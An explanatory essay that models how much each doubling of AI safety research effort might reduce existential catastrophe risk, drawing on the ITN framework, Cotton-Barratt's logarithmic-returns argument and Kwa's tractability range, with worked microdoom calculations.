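# How much does doubling the number of AI safety researchers reduce catastrophe risk? The model and the evidence for it

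## What the model says and how it is calculated

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people who fund it or work in it worry most about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Someone choosing between this work and another career, or a funder choosing between grants, needs to know both how large that risk is and how much one more researcher would reduce it.

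Nobody can observe how much additional researchers reduce the risk, because we can't rerun history without them, so estimates rely on a model. A simple model now in use assumes that each doubling of the field's effort reduces the risk by the same percentage, called the risk reduction per doubling, or r. If r is 5%, one doubling lowers a 10% risk to 9.5%, and the next lowers it to about 9.0%. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a calculator from 2026, uses 5% as its default, which is the lower end of a range from a forum comment.

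### Percentages, points and microdooms

A relative reduction is a share of the existing risk, while an absolute reduction is a number of percentage points. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an essay with several small models of what a career in the field achieves, uses absolute reductions, so a 10% reduction there lowers a 20% risk to 10%, or a 70% risk to 60%. A relative reduction of 10% would lower 20% to 18%, and 70% to 63%.

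In the per-doubling model, each doubling cuts the risk by a percentage of its current level, so people who disagree about the danger can use the same r. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, a relative cut of 5% lowers it by 0.05 percentage points, whereas an absolute cut of 5 points would be impossible. It is less clear whether people with very different estimates of the risk should use the same r. Someone who puts the risk at 50% probably does so because the problem looks hard, and doubling the effort on a hard problem may well achieve less.

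One researcher's effect is tiny in percentage points, so the essay measures it in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe (the essay's own phrase is "probability of existential risk"). With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. One weakness of the unit, which a reader raised in the comments, is that it refers to total existential risk over all time. Two people can agree on how much some work lowers the risk over a given period and still differ a hundredfold in microdooms if one expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times as long. A figure for the current risk therefore needs a stated period as well as a stated outcome.

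Marginal impact is what one more researcher adds, and it is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to join now. Average impact is the field's total effect divided by its size, and it can be many times larger. The microdooms essay gives both. In one of its models, 350 people have already lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each. In another, a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 points, with returns that grow as the logarithm of the workforce, and one career added to the existing 350 averts 49 microdooms. On the simplest reading of the logarithmic curve, these results are compatible, because the first 350 people have secured about 10 of the 20 points, an average near 290 microdooms each. That average is higher than the marginal figure because the earliest researchers each reduced the risk most.

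Effort has two common measures. Headcount is the number of people working on AI safety at one time, in full-time equivalents. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, adjusted for quality and usually expressed in researcher-years. Doubling one often doesn't double the other, and the numbers below differ a good deal depending on which measure they are based on.

### From charity evaluation to a doubling

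The question of what a doubling would achieve comes from research into where philanthropists should give. *ITN framework* (importance, tractability and neglectedness), a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces this approach to Holden Karnofsky. Around 2013 he was developing ways to compare causes for GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In a May 2013 post, GiveWell (2013) described looking for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money and attention relative to their importance and tractability. The post gives a set of questions to ask about every cause, not a formula, and acknowledges that the answers involve judgement calls.

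A year later, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* defined the three factors for political causes. Importance was the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large victory. Tractability was the prospect of winning one. Crowdedness was the extent to which advocates were already pushing for similar goals. Karnofsky warned that the factors overlap, because nobody can judge importance without some idea of which victories are possible, and gaps in the existing effort are a reason to think a cause tractable. His team could assess each factor only "at fairly low resolution".

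Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, modelled a research problem that might turn out to be easy or extremely hard. Suppose that people have already put z units of resources into it, and that one more unit raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra unit is worth kB/z. Cotton-Barratt noticed that these terms match the informal framework, with B as the scale of the problem, 1/z as its neglectedness and k as its tractability. He had not set out to reproduce the framework and took the match as some evidence in its favour. He also thought the match was useful because until then it "wasn't at all clear" how to put a number on tractability.

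If each unit of effort adds k/z to the chance of success, the units from z to 2z together add k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. With k = 1/15, a value he uses as an example, doubling all past effort adds about 4.6 percentage points to the chance of a solution.

In February 2017, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact, replaced its qualitative score for solvability, its word for tractability, with the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would be expected to solve (80,000 Hours, 2017). It suggested that a doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, and perhaps an additional 1% where progress is slow. The organisation credited Cotton-Barratt's work in particular. It called the new version mathematically clean but said that assigning the scores "remains difficult".

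### How the three factors multiply

Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, writes the factors as fractions:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person (or extra dollar)

The three fractions are arranged so that when they are multiplied, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra person. Someone who has no idea what one more person achieves may still be able to guess each fraction, and the cancelling guarantees that the three guesses together leave nothing out. The method fails only when a problem has no resources at all, because any addition is then an infinite percentage increase and the product has no meaning.

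80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores problems on scale, neglectedness and solvability, with every two points standing for a factor of ten. A problem gets 16 for scale if solving it would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, 6 for neglectedness if 1,000 people work on it full time, and 6 for solvability if doubling their effort would solve 10% of it. The total is 28, which 80,000 Hours translates into a reduction in existential risk of 0.001% for each extra person. Direct multiplication gives the same result: 10% × 10% × 1/1,000 is one in 100,000, or 10 microdooms.

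80,000 Hours calls such conversions "extremely approximate" and prefers to use the scores to compare problems. Even then, it considers two problems close if their totals differ by 3 points or fewer. It designed the scoring system to find differences of a hundredfold or more. On its solvability scale, 1% scores 4, 5% scores about 5.4 and 10% scores 6. Whether doubling AI safety work removes 1% or 10% of the risk therefore changes the score by 2 points, which is within the range 80,000 Hours considers close, although it changes the value of a career about tenfold.

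Two of 80,000 Hours' conventions carry over to estimates for AI safety. First, it scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. An r of 5% can therefore mean steady small gains in safety, or a one-in-twenty chance that a doubling produces a breakthrough that removes the danger. The average is the same, though in the breakthrough case most added researchers would change nothing. Second, 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct effort by people consciously working on the problem, because indirect effort is hard to measure. If much of the useful progress comes from indirect effort, doubling direct effort solves less of the problem, and the solvability score should be lower.

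The definition of solvability is also ambiguous. 80,000 Hours first defines it as the fraction of "the problem" that a doubling would solve, and later in the same article as the fraction of "the remaining problem". If each doubling solves 5% of the original problem, returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling yields the same absolute progress. A 10% risk falls to 9.5%, 9.0% and 8.5%, and reaches zero after 20 doublings. If each doubling solves 5% of what remains, the reductions shrink along with the risk, which never reaches zero. The two versions stay close at first, giving 8.50% and 8.57% after three doublings, but 5.0% and 6.0% after ten. The choice hardly matters when estimating the effect of one more researcher, but the AI safety estimates use r to mean a constant fraction of the remaining risk, which matches only the second definition.

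### The formula

Let E₀ be the present amount of effort and R₀ the present risk. The risk at some other amount of effort, E, is

R(E) = R₀ × (E/E₀)^(−b)

The exponent b fixes how fast the risk falls, and r determines it. Put E = 2E₀, so that effort has doubled. The formula gives R₀ × 2^(−b), and by the definition of r the risk must now be R₀ × (1 − r). Setting the two equal gives 2^(−b) = 1 − r, and taking logarithms to base 2,

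b = −log₂(1 − r)

At r = 5%, b is 0.074. For small values, b is about 1.44 times r, which is good enough for mental arithmetic.

To find the marginal effect, take the derivative of R(E) with respect to E. It is −b × R₀ × E₀^b × E^(−b−1), and since R₀ × (E/E₀)^(−b) is just R, this tidies up to −bR/E. One more unit of effort therefore lowers the risk by

R × b / E

Adding one person to a field of E people grows it by a fraction 1/E, and each 1% of growth reduces the risk by about b% of its current level. Economists would call b an elasticity.

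The expression still contains the three factors, with R as the scale, b as the tractability and 1/E as the neglectedness. A commenter under Kwa's essay reached the same expression by starting from a definition of tractability as the benefit from one more unit of resources, times the resources already in use, divided by the value of solving the whole problem. If the whole problem is the remaining risk, tractability defined this way equals b.

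In this expression, the marginal effect is proportional to the current risk, so assuming a 1% risk gives a tenth of the effect that assuming a 10% risk does. The effect is also inversely proportional to effort and, for values of r up to about 10%, very nearly proportional to r. An error by a factor of five in any of these three inputs therefore changes the result by a factor of about five.

### A worked example

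Suppose the risk is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the field has 1,100 people, the size the 2026 calculator assumes. At r = 5%, the marginal effect is 0.10 × 0.074 / 1,100, or 6.7 millionths. One added researcher therefore averts 6.7 microdooms. At 8,000 lives per microdoom, that is about 54,000 present lives in expectation.

| r | b | Risk after one doubling | Microdooms averted per added researcher | Doublings needed to halve the risk | Headcount at that point |
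|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0145 | 9.9% | 1.3 | 69 | about 6 × 10²³ |
| 5% | 0.0740 | 9.5% | 6.7 | 13.5 | about 13 million |
| 10% | 0.1520 | 9.0% | 13.8 | 6.6 | about 105,000 |

The number of doublings needed to halve the risk is 1/b, whatever the starting risk or the size of the field. The last column shows how many researchers that would take. At r = 5%, each newcomer averts enough microdooms to do an enormous amount of good by the standards of ordinary charity, yet 13 million researchers would be needed to bring a 10% risk down to 5%. Both can be true because a newcomer's value is a very small change in probability multiplied by the size of what is at stake. An advocate who quotes 54,000 lives and a sceptic who says that no plausible growth in staff will halve the risk could therefore be using the same value of r.

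The marginal figure applies only to the next researcher, and each one after that averts less risk. Doubling the field to 2,200 at r = 5% removes half a percentage point of risk, an average of 4.5 microdooms for each of the 1,100 newcomers. The first averts 6.7 microdooms and the last averts 3.2. Multiplying the three factors, as in the 80,000 Hours tables, gives a lower answer than the derivative because it spreads the effect of a whole doubling evenly over everyone who joins. With identical inputs, the two methods differ by a factor of about one and a half, which is small compared with the uncertainty in r.

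If the formula held all the way back to a single researcher, then at r = 5% the risk with that one person would have been 16.8%, and the present field would have removed 6.8 percentage points of it. That is about 62 microdooms per person on average, nine times the reduction from adding one person today. At r = 10% the risk with one researcher would have been 29%. Somewhere above r = 20% it would have passed 100%, which is impossible, so r can't be 25% if today's risk is 10% and every doubling since the first researcher has worked equally well. This limit on r is soft, because returns need not have been constant for so long. At zero effort the formula breaks down altogether, since it gives an infinite risk. It describes some range of doublings around the present, and an author who uses it should have a view about how wide that range is. *ITN framework* similarly warns that the framework behind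 the formula suits problems with diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones. The arithmetic can't settle whether AI safety is such a problem, which is a question for theory.

### People or accumulated work

So far E has been a number of people, but it can instead measure all the quality-adjusted work done to date. With the calculator's assumed total of 15,000 researcher-years, and the same 10% risk and r of 5%, one added researcher-year averts 0.10 × 0.074 / 15,000, or about 0.5 microdooms.

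That is about a fourteenth of the earlier 6.7, but it is the effect of one year of work, while 6.7 is the effect of one person, however long they stay. The two results agree for somebody who contributes 13.6 years of average-quality work, because 15,000 divided by 1,100 is 13.6. Somebody who contributes five years averts about 2.5 microdooms on the cumulative measure. The headcount formula gives 6.7 whether the person stays for five years or thirty, because it does not include time. This is a serious defect for anyone who expects the decisive period to come soon.

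The difference is as large for the field as for the individual. If funders doubled the headcount overnight, from 1,100 to 2,200, and held it there for five years, with each person producing one researcher-year annually, the stock would grow to 26,000 researcher-years instead of 20,500. That is 27% more accumulated work, or about a third of a doubling. If 5% is the reduction per doubling of accumulated work, the risk at the end of the five years would be 1.7% lower, in relative terms, than without the new staff. If 5% is the reduction per doubling of headcount, the risk would be 5% lower, which is about three times the reduction.

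Cotton-Barratt pointed out that when annual spending grows at a constant rate, total spending to date grows at the same rate. The same is true of people, so in a field that has long grown steadily, the headcount and the stock of work double together, and past experience can't show which of them drives the results. The two grow at different rates when the field's growth speeds up or slows down, so the distinction matters to a funder considering a sudden expansion.

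His own paper uses both measures. When a single funder pays for all the research, neglectedness is one over the total spent so far. When many others are also paying and their spending grows exponentially, it is one over current annual spending, because an extra dollar brings the solution forward by the time the field takes to spend a dollar. In his example of nuclear fusion, he assumed $5 billion a year in spending, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from success, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. This gave an expected benefit of $22 per extra dollar, which he offered as a rough first estimate. It measures the benefit of reaching a solution sooner, whereas the AI safety model measures the reduction in the chance of disaster. Finishing safety research a year sooner has no benefit if it still finishes after the disaster.

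The stock of past work is also harder to count than the number of researchers. Cotton-Barratt's relation between the two gives a rough check. If yearly effort has always grown at a rate f, the stock equals the current yearly effort divided by 1 − 1/(1 + f). With 1,100 researcher-years of work a year now and past growth of 20% a year, the stock would be 6,600 researcher-years. A stock of 15,000 would require past growth of only about 8% a year. With r unchanged, using 6,600 instead of 15,000 raises the estimated effect of an added researcher-year from 0.5 to 1.1 microdooms averted.

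Authors sometimes mix the measures. The calculator defines its 5% per doubling of cumulative research effort, but in the discussion underneath, its author describes the parameter as a percentage "per doubling of staff". 80,000 Hours lets estimators choose a measure as long as they use the same one for neglectedness and solvability. In the formula, r and E therefore have to refer to the same kind of effort, so a value of r guessed per doubling of staff should not be divided by a stock of researcher-years.

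## Theoretical reasons to expect a steady return per doubling

The main argument that each doubling of effort might remove the same share of a risk comes from Cotton-Barratt, who presented an early version at a conference in Oxford in July 2014 and developed it in a series of posts over the following months. He argues that if we don't know how much work a problem needs, even to within a factor of ten, we have no reason to expect one doubling of the work to matter much more than the next.

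### A threshold at an unknown height

The argument covers problems that people have to solve only once and can't easily compare with earlier tasks. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. He gives each problem a difficulty, D, the amount of resources needed to solve it completely. Spending less than D achieves nothing.

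Suppose the work so far comes to 100 units and solving the problem takes D units in total. Doubling the work solves the problem if D is 150 and has no effect if D is 300. For someone who doesn't know D, the value of doubling depends on the probability that D lies between 100 and 200. Someone who relies on a single best guess can misjudge that value. With a best guess of 300, they may conclude that doubling is pointless, although D could well be 180. With a best guess of 150, they may wrongly feel sure that doubling will solve the problem.

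Cotton-Barratt focuses on problems whose difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His rough test is that no range of difficulty from X to 10X should contain more than 30% of the probability. A probability curve that passes this test must be fairly wide on a logarithmic scale of difficulty, and he approximates it with a flat one. In his illustration, the flat curve is never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

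On a logarithmic scale every doubling has the same width, so under a flat curve every doubling covers the same share of the probability. If x is the least effort that could plausibly solve the problem and y the most, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose that y is about a million times x. A factor of a million is 20 doublings, so each doubling has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold. Going from 1 unit to 2 has the same chance as going from 500,000 to a million, but the later doubling takes 500,000 times as much effort. The return per doubling therefore stays level while the return per unit of effort falls steeply.

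The 30% test also puts a rough ceiling on the return per doubling. If the curve is flat, 30% per factor of ten is 9% per doubling. Anyone who expects much more than that from a doubling at the outset must think they know the order of magnitude of the difficulty fairly well. The ceiling depends on the 30%, however, which Cotton-Barratt says users can adjust to make the test stricter or looser.

### After ten failures

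The 5% in the example is the estimate before work begins. Suppose researchers have completed ten doublings, spending about 1,000 times the minimum, and still have no solution. They have ruled out the easier half of the range, so all the remaining probability lies in the other ten doublings, and the next one has a 10% chance of success.

To convert this into risk, suppose that catastrophe is certain unless somebody solves the problem first. The risk is then the chance that the problem remains unsolved, which starts at 100% and falls by 5 percentage points with each doubling. After ten doublings it is 50%, and the eleventh lowers it to 45%. The relative reduction, r, is therefore 5% for the first doubling but 10% for the eleventh, and it would be 20% for the sixteenth.

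This holds even if nobody has observed the ten failures. If the field is on course to complete ten doublings before dangerous AI arrives, the risk is 50%, and an eleventh doubling would cut it by a tenth, to 45%.

An equal chance per doubling at the outset therefore gives a constant absolute reduction, whereas the AI safety estimates assume a constant relative one. That requires a different set of beliefs about difficulty, which Cotton-Barratt also describes. A person with no information at all about the scale of a problem should use a prior that looks the same at every scale. Once that person takes into account that z units of work have failed, the result is a Pareto distribution, a curve with a very long tail. One more unit of work then has a chance of success of

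α / z

where α sets how thick the tail is. If the risk is proportional to the chance that the problem remains unsolved, multiplying it by α/z gives exactly the marginal effect in the AI safety model, R × b / E, with α in the role of b. Assuming a constant r is the same as believing in a Pareto distribution of difficulty.

The belief is odd when r is small. At r = 5%, it implies an even chance that the problem needs more than about 12,000 times the effort so far. Cotton-Barratt notes that a Pareto distribution also always leaves some chance of solving the problem in the next minute, even when researchers can see that they are nowhere near. He adds that it implies enough work would certainly solve the problem, although some problems turn out to be impossible. He sees no way of deriving α from first principles, so theory gives a reason for the shape of the curve but not a value for α. He suggests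 estimating α from a very broad class of problems that people have already solved.

A third pattern is possible because failed effort is itself evidence that a problem is hard, as people who discussed Kwa's essay on tractability pointed out. For example, a problem might have a 20% chance of being an easy type, where each doubling has a 21% chance of success, and an 80% chance of being a hard type, where each has only a 1% chance. The first doubling then has a 5% chance of success, the same as in the other two cases. Each failure makes the hard type more likely, which lowers the chance that the next doubling succeeds.

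| Doublings that have already failed | Difficulty evenly spread over 20 doublings | Pareto distribution | Easy or hard type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 1.2% |

All three sets of beliefs are reasonable for someone who knows very little, yet after ten failures they give values of r that differ almost sevenfold. AI safety has doubled about ten times in growing from one researcher to the 1,100 assumed in the 2026 calculator. The field hasn't made a single all-or-nothing attempt, and its researchers can see partial progress. But anyone who infers r from the problem still being open must first decide which column applies.

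### How much work remains

For the evenly spread case, Cotton-Barratt gives an expression for tractability that also works after some effort has failed. Let p be the probability that people will have solved the problem by the time total effort reaches y. Written per doubling, his expression becomes

r = p / (number of doublings between the present effort and y)

An r of 5% or 10% then reflects a belief about how much work remains and whether the problem can be solved at all. He gives two examples of such beliefs when working out how much society should spend on research. One is a 50% chance of a solution before total research reaches 1,000 times the amount done so far, and the other is a two-in-three chance before it reaches 100 times that amount. These happen to give values of r of almost exactly 5% and 10%. The table adds his assumption for nuclear fusion and some other cases.

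| Chance of a solution | By the time total effort has grown | r |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000-fold | 1% |
| 50% | 1,000-fold | 5% |
| 100% | 1,000,000-fold | 5% |
| 50% (fusion) | 100-fold | 7.5% |
| 67% | 100-fold | 10% |
| 50% | 10-fold | 15% |

A thousandfold increase on the calculator's total of 15,000 researcher-years is 15 million researcher-years. Someone who accepts r = 5% on these grounds believes that this much work would have an even chance of solving AI safety. Someone who thinks a tenfold increase, to 150,000 researcher-years, would give an even chance should use r = 15%.

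Cotton-Barratt thinks that tractability may matter less than scale or neglectedness, because the uncertain amount of work needed affects r only through a logarithm. Raising y from a thousand times the present effort to a million times, with p unchanged, only halves r. He makes two exceptions. If the problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, p is tiny, so r is too. If the problem is soluble but certainly not soon, like sending people to other stars, the next doubling falls below the range where success is plausible, so its chance of success is close to zero whatever p is.

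Neither exception is easy to dismiss for AI safety. Some of the people who worry most about AI do so because they suspect that no method now in sight can reliably control systems much more capable than humans. They would assign a low p. The logarithm doesn't shrink an error in p, so mistaking a 10% chance that the problem is soluble for a 50% chance makes r five times too high.

### From a single problem to a field

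AI safety consists of many problems, and solving some of them may reduce the risk even if others remain unsolved. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extends the argument to whole fields, proposing that the total output of a field with many disparate problems tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources put in. Cotton-Barratt later found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had claimed the same law for science in 1978, inferring it from the record of discoveries.

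In a field with many problems, the actual returns would follow the curve, not just the expected returns as with a single problem. For example, a field might have ten problems at each of the difficulties 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all equally valuable. Researchers who solve the easiest first need 70 units of effort for the 30 problems of difficulties 1, 2 and 4, and another 80 for the ten of difficulty 8. Each further group of ten takes roughly as much effort as all the previous groups combined, so every doubling of total effort yields about ten more solutions.

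Cotton-Barratt gets this result by assuming that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that the benefit of solving a problem doesn't depend much on its difficulty, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. The result doesn't require researchers to choose their problems well. He found roughly logarithmic returns both for a field that always takes the problem with the best remaining ratio of benefit to cost and for one that divides its effort equally among all the problems at once.

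His spreadsheet examples fit logarithmic returns only approximately. Under exactly logarithmic returns, doubling total effort halves the value of another unit. With 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and equal effort on all the open ones, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort reduced that value by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He suspects the gap comes from the setup, because the list of problems is fixed and each remaining problem gets more attention as others are solved, while real fields tend to discover new questions as they grow.

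For AI safety, the assumptions about benefit seem less likely to hold than the one about difficulty. If the problems that matter most are also the hardest, early doublings will achieve little and later ones more. If one discovery would be worth more than all the rest, the field behaves like a single problem with an unknown threshold, for which Cotton-Barratt recommends the simpler model.

Even if solutions arrive at a steady rate per doubling, the effect on risk depends on how they combine. To explain why manufacturing costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so two that would each halve the cost alone together cut it to a quarter. Risk would likewise fall by a constant r of 5% per doubling if each one added a safeguard that independently stopped one in twenty of the disasters still getting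 through. But if leaving any one of several problems unsolved is enough to cause disaster, solving all but one doesn't reduce the risk. The law of logarithmic returns concerns the number and value of solutions, so it can't be used to determine which of these descriptions fits AI.

The logarithmic law should also fit young fields least well. Cotton-Barratt expects returns early in a field's life to be higher than the law implies, and cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. Under a square-root relation, each doubling produces about 41% more than the doubling before it. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well a count of first-rate contributors measures progress, so this is at most weak evidence that r may not be constant while AI safety is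 new.

### A hundredfold range around 10%

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa assumes logarithmic returns and asks how much tractability could differ between problems. His baseline is a 10% chance of solving a problem per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so it would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are soluble in theory are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, he believes, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis, an open question in mathematics.

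In the other direction, a single doubling would solve about 100% of a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline. Kwa thinks such problems are rarely also large and neglected. Most problems worth discussing should therefore fall between 1% and 100% solved per doubling, a hundredfold range, compared with the 10,000-fold range that the 80,000 Hours solvability scale allows.

A reader asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion by taking each doubling of resources to solve a similar fraction of a problem. Kwa replied that he assumes tractability changes little as a given problem attracts more resources, and derives from this that it differs little between problems. That seems fair, but he stipulates the 10% baseline without deriving it, and any number from 5% to 20% would have served as well. His argument counts against the claim that AI safety is a thousand times less tractable than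 other soluble problems, but it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 5% or 2%.

Kwa lists the circumstances in which a problem can fall outside the range:

- Returns may be far from logarithmic. His example is a pile of rubbish in a backyard, which costs about the same per load to haul away from start to finish. If the work so far has cleared 5% of such a pile, the next doubling clears 5%, the one after that 10%, and the one after that 20%.
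- The problem may be insoluble in theory, as teleportation would be if the laws of physics forbid it.
- Nobody may have a plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin.

The last of these exceptions is the most relevant here. A commenter under the essay connected it to the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, which Rob Bensinger reported as "we don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". People who share that view have a principled reason to put r below 1%, at least for the kinds of research now under way. People who think current methods are making progress can reject the exception. The two groups disagree about the state of the research, and a general argument about doublings won't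 resolve that.

The lower limit depends heavily on what researchers can still try, as another exchange under the essay shows. One participant thought that a student who had spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success probably had more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100, since there might be a trick. Another answered that a student who has used up every tool they know, and can't get hints or learn new material, could reasonably put the chance below 1%. A field that is gaining new ideas and people looks more like a student who can still learn. The same discussion included a rough count of 100,000 hours spent on technical alignment (20 researchers working 20 hours a week for five years) without producing a consensus on a solution.

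### Where the curve fails

The first commenter on Kwa's essay calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", an assumption to use until you know more about the problem. The commenter gives the COVID vaccine as an example where we do know more. When the disease appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine, but doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would plainly not have solved the problem, because neither sum could deliver doses to billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had an appreciable chance. The commenter adds that early work can still be valuable if it attracts later funding, but much larger sums were obviously already on their way for the vaccine.

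Cotton-Barratt allows for this kind of case. If one part of a task predictably takes 1,000 units of resources and the rest is of unknown difficulty, nobody can finish the task with less than 1,000, and the probability may be concentrated just above that amount. If there is a slow but reliable method that requires 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that amount. AI safety could have a minimum of the first kind if, say, making AI systems safe required a large and fairly predictable amount of testing at every company, on top of whatever researchers discover. Doublings would then achieve nothing until one crossed the minimum, and that one might achieve a great deal.

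Very small fields pose a different problem. Another reader of Kwa's essay had looked for ways to fund adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations working on it. Near-total neglect can be a sign that something is blocking the work. AI safety already has organisations and staff, so it is past that stage, though some of its branches may not be.

Diminishing returns can also be milder than logarithmic. *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post on return curves, notes that in 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns with an exponent of 0.375. Under that curve, doubling spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. For an AI safety model with r = 5%, the fall is 52.5%. The same post quotes Open Philanthropy as treating returns to its grants as logarithmic "by default". Open Philanthropy based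 this on Cotton-Barratt's model, so its practice isn't independent support for logarithmic returns.

Estimates for AI safety usually apply r to the whole risk of catastrophe, which can overstate tractability because researchers of a given kind may be able to affect only part of that risk, however many of them there are. Suppose the total risk is 10%, and technical research can affect only 4 percentage points of it because the other 6 come from reckless or malicious decisions that such research can't prevent. If each doubling removes 10% of the part that research can affect, the first doubling lowers the total from 10% to 9.6%, so r is 4%, not 10%. r also falls with each doubling, because the part that research can't affect becomes a larger share of the remaining risk. After ten doublings, the total risk is 7.4%, and the next doubling removes only 1.9% of it.

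An analyst who relies on Kwa's range can miss this error. For example, an analyst might start with the danger that developers lose control of their systems, then widen the problem to include the fair division of everything humanity might ever gain from AI, which nobody yet knows how to influence. If this makes the problem 1,000 times larger, the share of it that the same research solves should fall by a factor of 1,000. But an analyst who trusts that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100 will lower it by at most that much, so the same work will appear at least ten times as valuable. It is safer to define the risk as the part that the researchers in question could plausibly affect, and to count everyone already working on that part.

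### Hard problems and the size of the field

A low r doesn't by itself mean that society should put fewer people on a problem, but it should make the field much less attractive to an individual choosing a career. If the current risk is 10% and the field has 1,100 researchers, one more researcher averts 91 microdooms when r is 50% and 6.7 when r is 5%.

On the optimist's view, risk falls quickly as the field grows, and so does the value of each additional researcher. When the field is about 17 times its present size, an additional researcher is worth the same on both views. At 100 times, an additional researcher averts about five times as much risk on the pessimist's view, because much more of the risk remains. If the stakes justify growing the field that far, the pessimist should want a larger field than the optimist does.

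In arguments about r, someone who says that AI safety is extremely difficult may be arguing for a very large research programme, and the value of adding one researcher today is a poor guide to whether that programme is worthwhile. Equally, a career adviser can't infer from the difficulty of the problem that the next recruit will do a lot of good.

### How far theory narrows the figure

Suppose that AI safety has at least an even chance of being solved within some multiple of the work done so far, and that this multiple is between ten and a million. Suppose also that difficulty is evenly spread on a logarithmic scale and that the next doubling already falls within the plausible range. Cotton-Barratt's expression then gives values of r from 2.5%, for an even chance within a million-fold increase, to 30%, for certain success within a tenfold increase. The usual 5 to 10% falls well within this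 range, but so do many values that nobody uses. If the chance of a solution is only one in ten, the bottom of the range drops to 0.5%.

Narrowing this further takes knowledge of the problem itself. *Should you still use the ITN framework?*, a 2022 essay, lists diminishing returns among the often mistaken assumptions that the three-factor framework leads people to make. It recommends making estimates by breaking a problem down in whatever way suits the available facts. For AI safety, that could mean asking what a specific group of additional researchers would work on, how likely they are to succeed before dangerous systems arrive, and how much of the risk a success would remove. These answers are also guesses at present, but researchers can dispute them one at a time, which is hard to do with a single percentage per doubling.

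## The figures that authors have chosen

People who need a value for r have mostly had to choose one. The commonly used range of 5 to 10% comes from a 2022 forum comment that corrected a table by Jordan Taylor. Taylor was a PhD student who worked on simulating quantum systems and hoped to move into AI safety.

### From an average to a doubling

The table showed what a career in AI safety might achieve under different opinions about AI and the long-term future. Taylor concluded that those opinions would have to shift a long way before the career stopped looking worthwhile. To reject the career, someone would need to be confident that the field will be well staffed, that its work will very probably be useless and that humanity will soon die out anyway.

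In the scenarios where safety work could matter, Taylor gave the field a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Taylor then divided the 10% by the expected number of people in the field to estimate the effect of one career. With 1,000 people, the estimate is 100 microdooms per person, before accounting for the chance that AI is misaligned. With 100 people, Taylor's original lower bound, it is 1,000 microdooms. A reader pointed out that more than 100 people already worked on AI safety, and Taylor agreed that the bound was probably too low.

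Taylor defended using an average by arguing that newcomers can't know whether they will be among the few most productive researchers. That is a reason to prefer the mean to the median, but it doesn't address the problem the commenter noticed, which is that the table gives average impact, not marginal impact. If 1,000 people have a 10% chance of averting disaster, 500 people would have a good deal more than a 5% chance.

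The commenter suggested spreading the chance of success over doublings of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort, so that each doubling within some range removes the same percentage of the risk. This lowers the estimate for one more person, but the estimate is higher if disaster is likely with no safety work at all, because each doubling then has more risk to remove. The commenter thought the results could be only a bit smaller than Taylor's if the next doubling were expected to cut the risk by 5 to 10%.

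The comment gives no evidence for that range. With a 10% chance of success, the risk R is 90%. If one person supplies a thousandth of the total effort, the marginal effect, R × b / E, is 67 microdooms at r = 5% and 137 at r = 10%, compared with Taylor's 100. The two methods agree at r = 7.4%. At 1 to 2%, the result would be 13 to 26 microdooms, and the table would need a large correction. So r has to be roughly 5 to 10% for the table to be about right despite the commenter's objection, and citing the comment as a source for r mistakes this condition for a finding.

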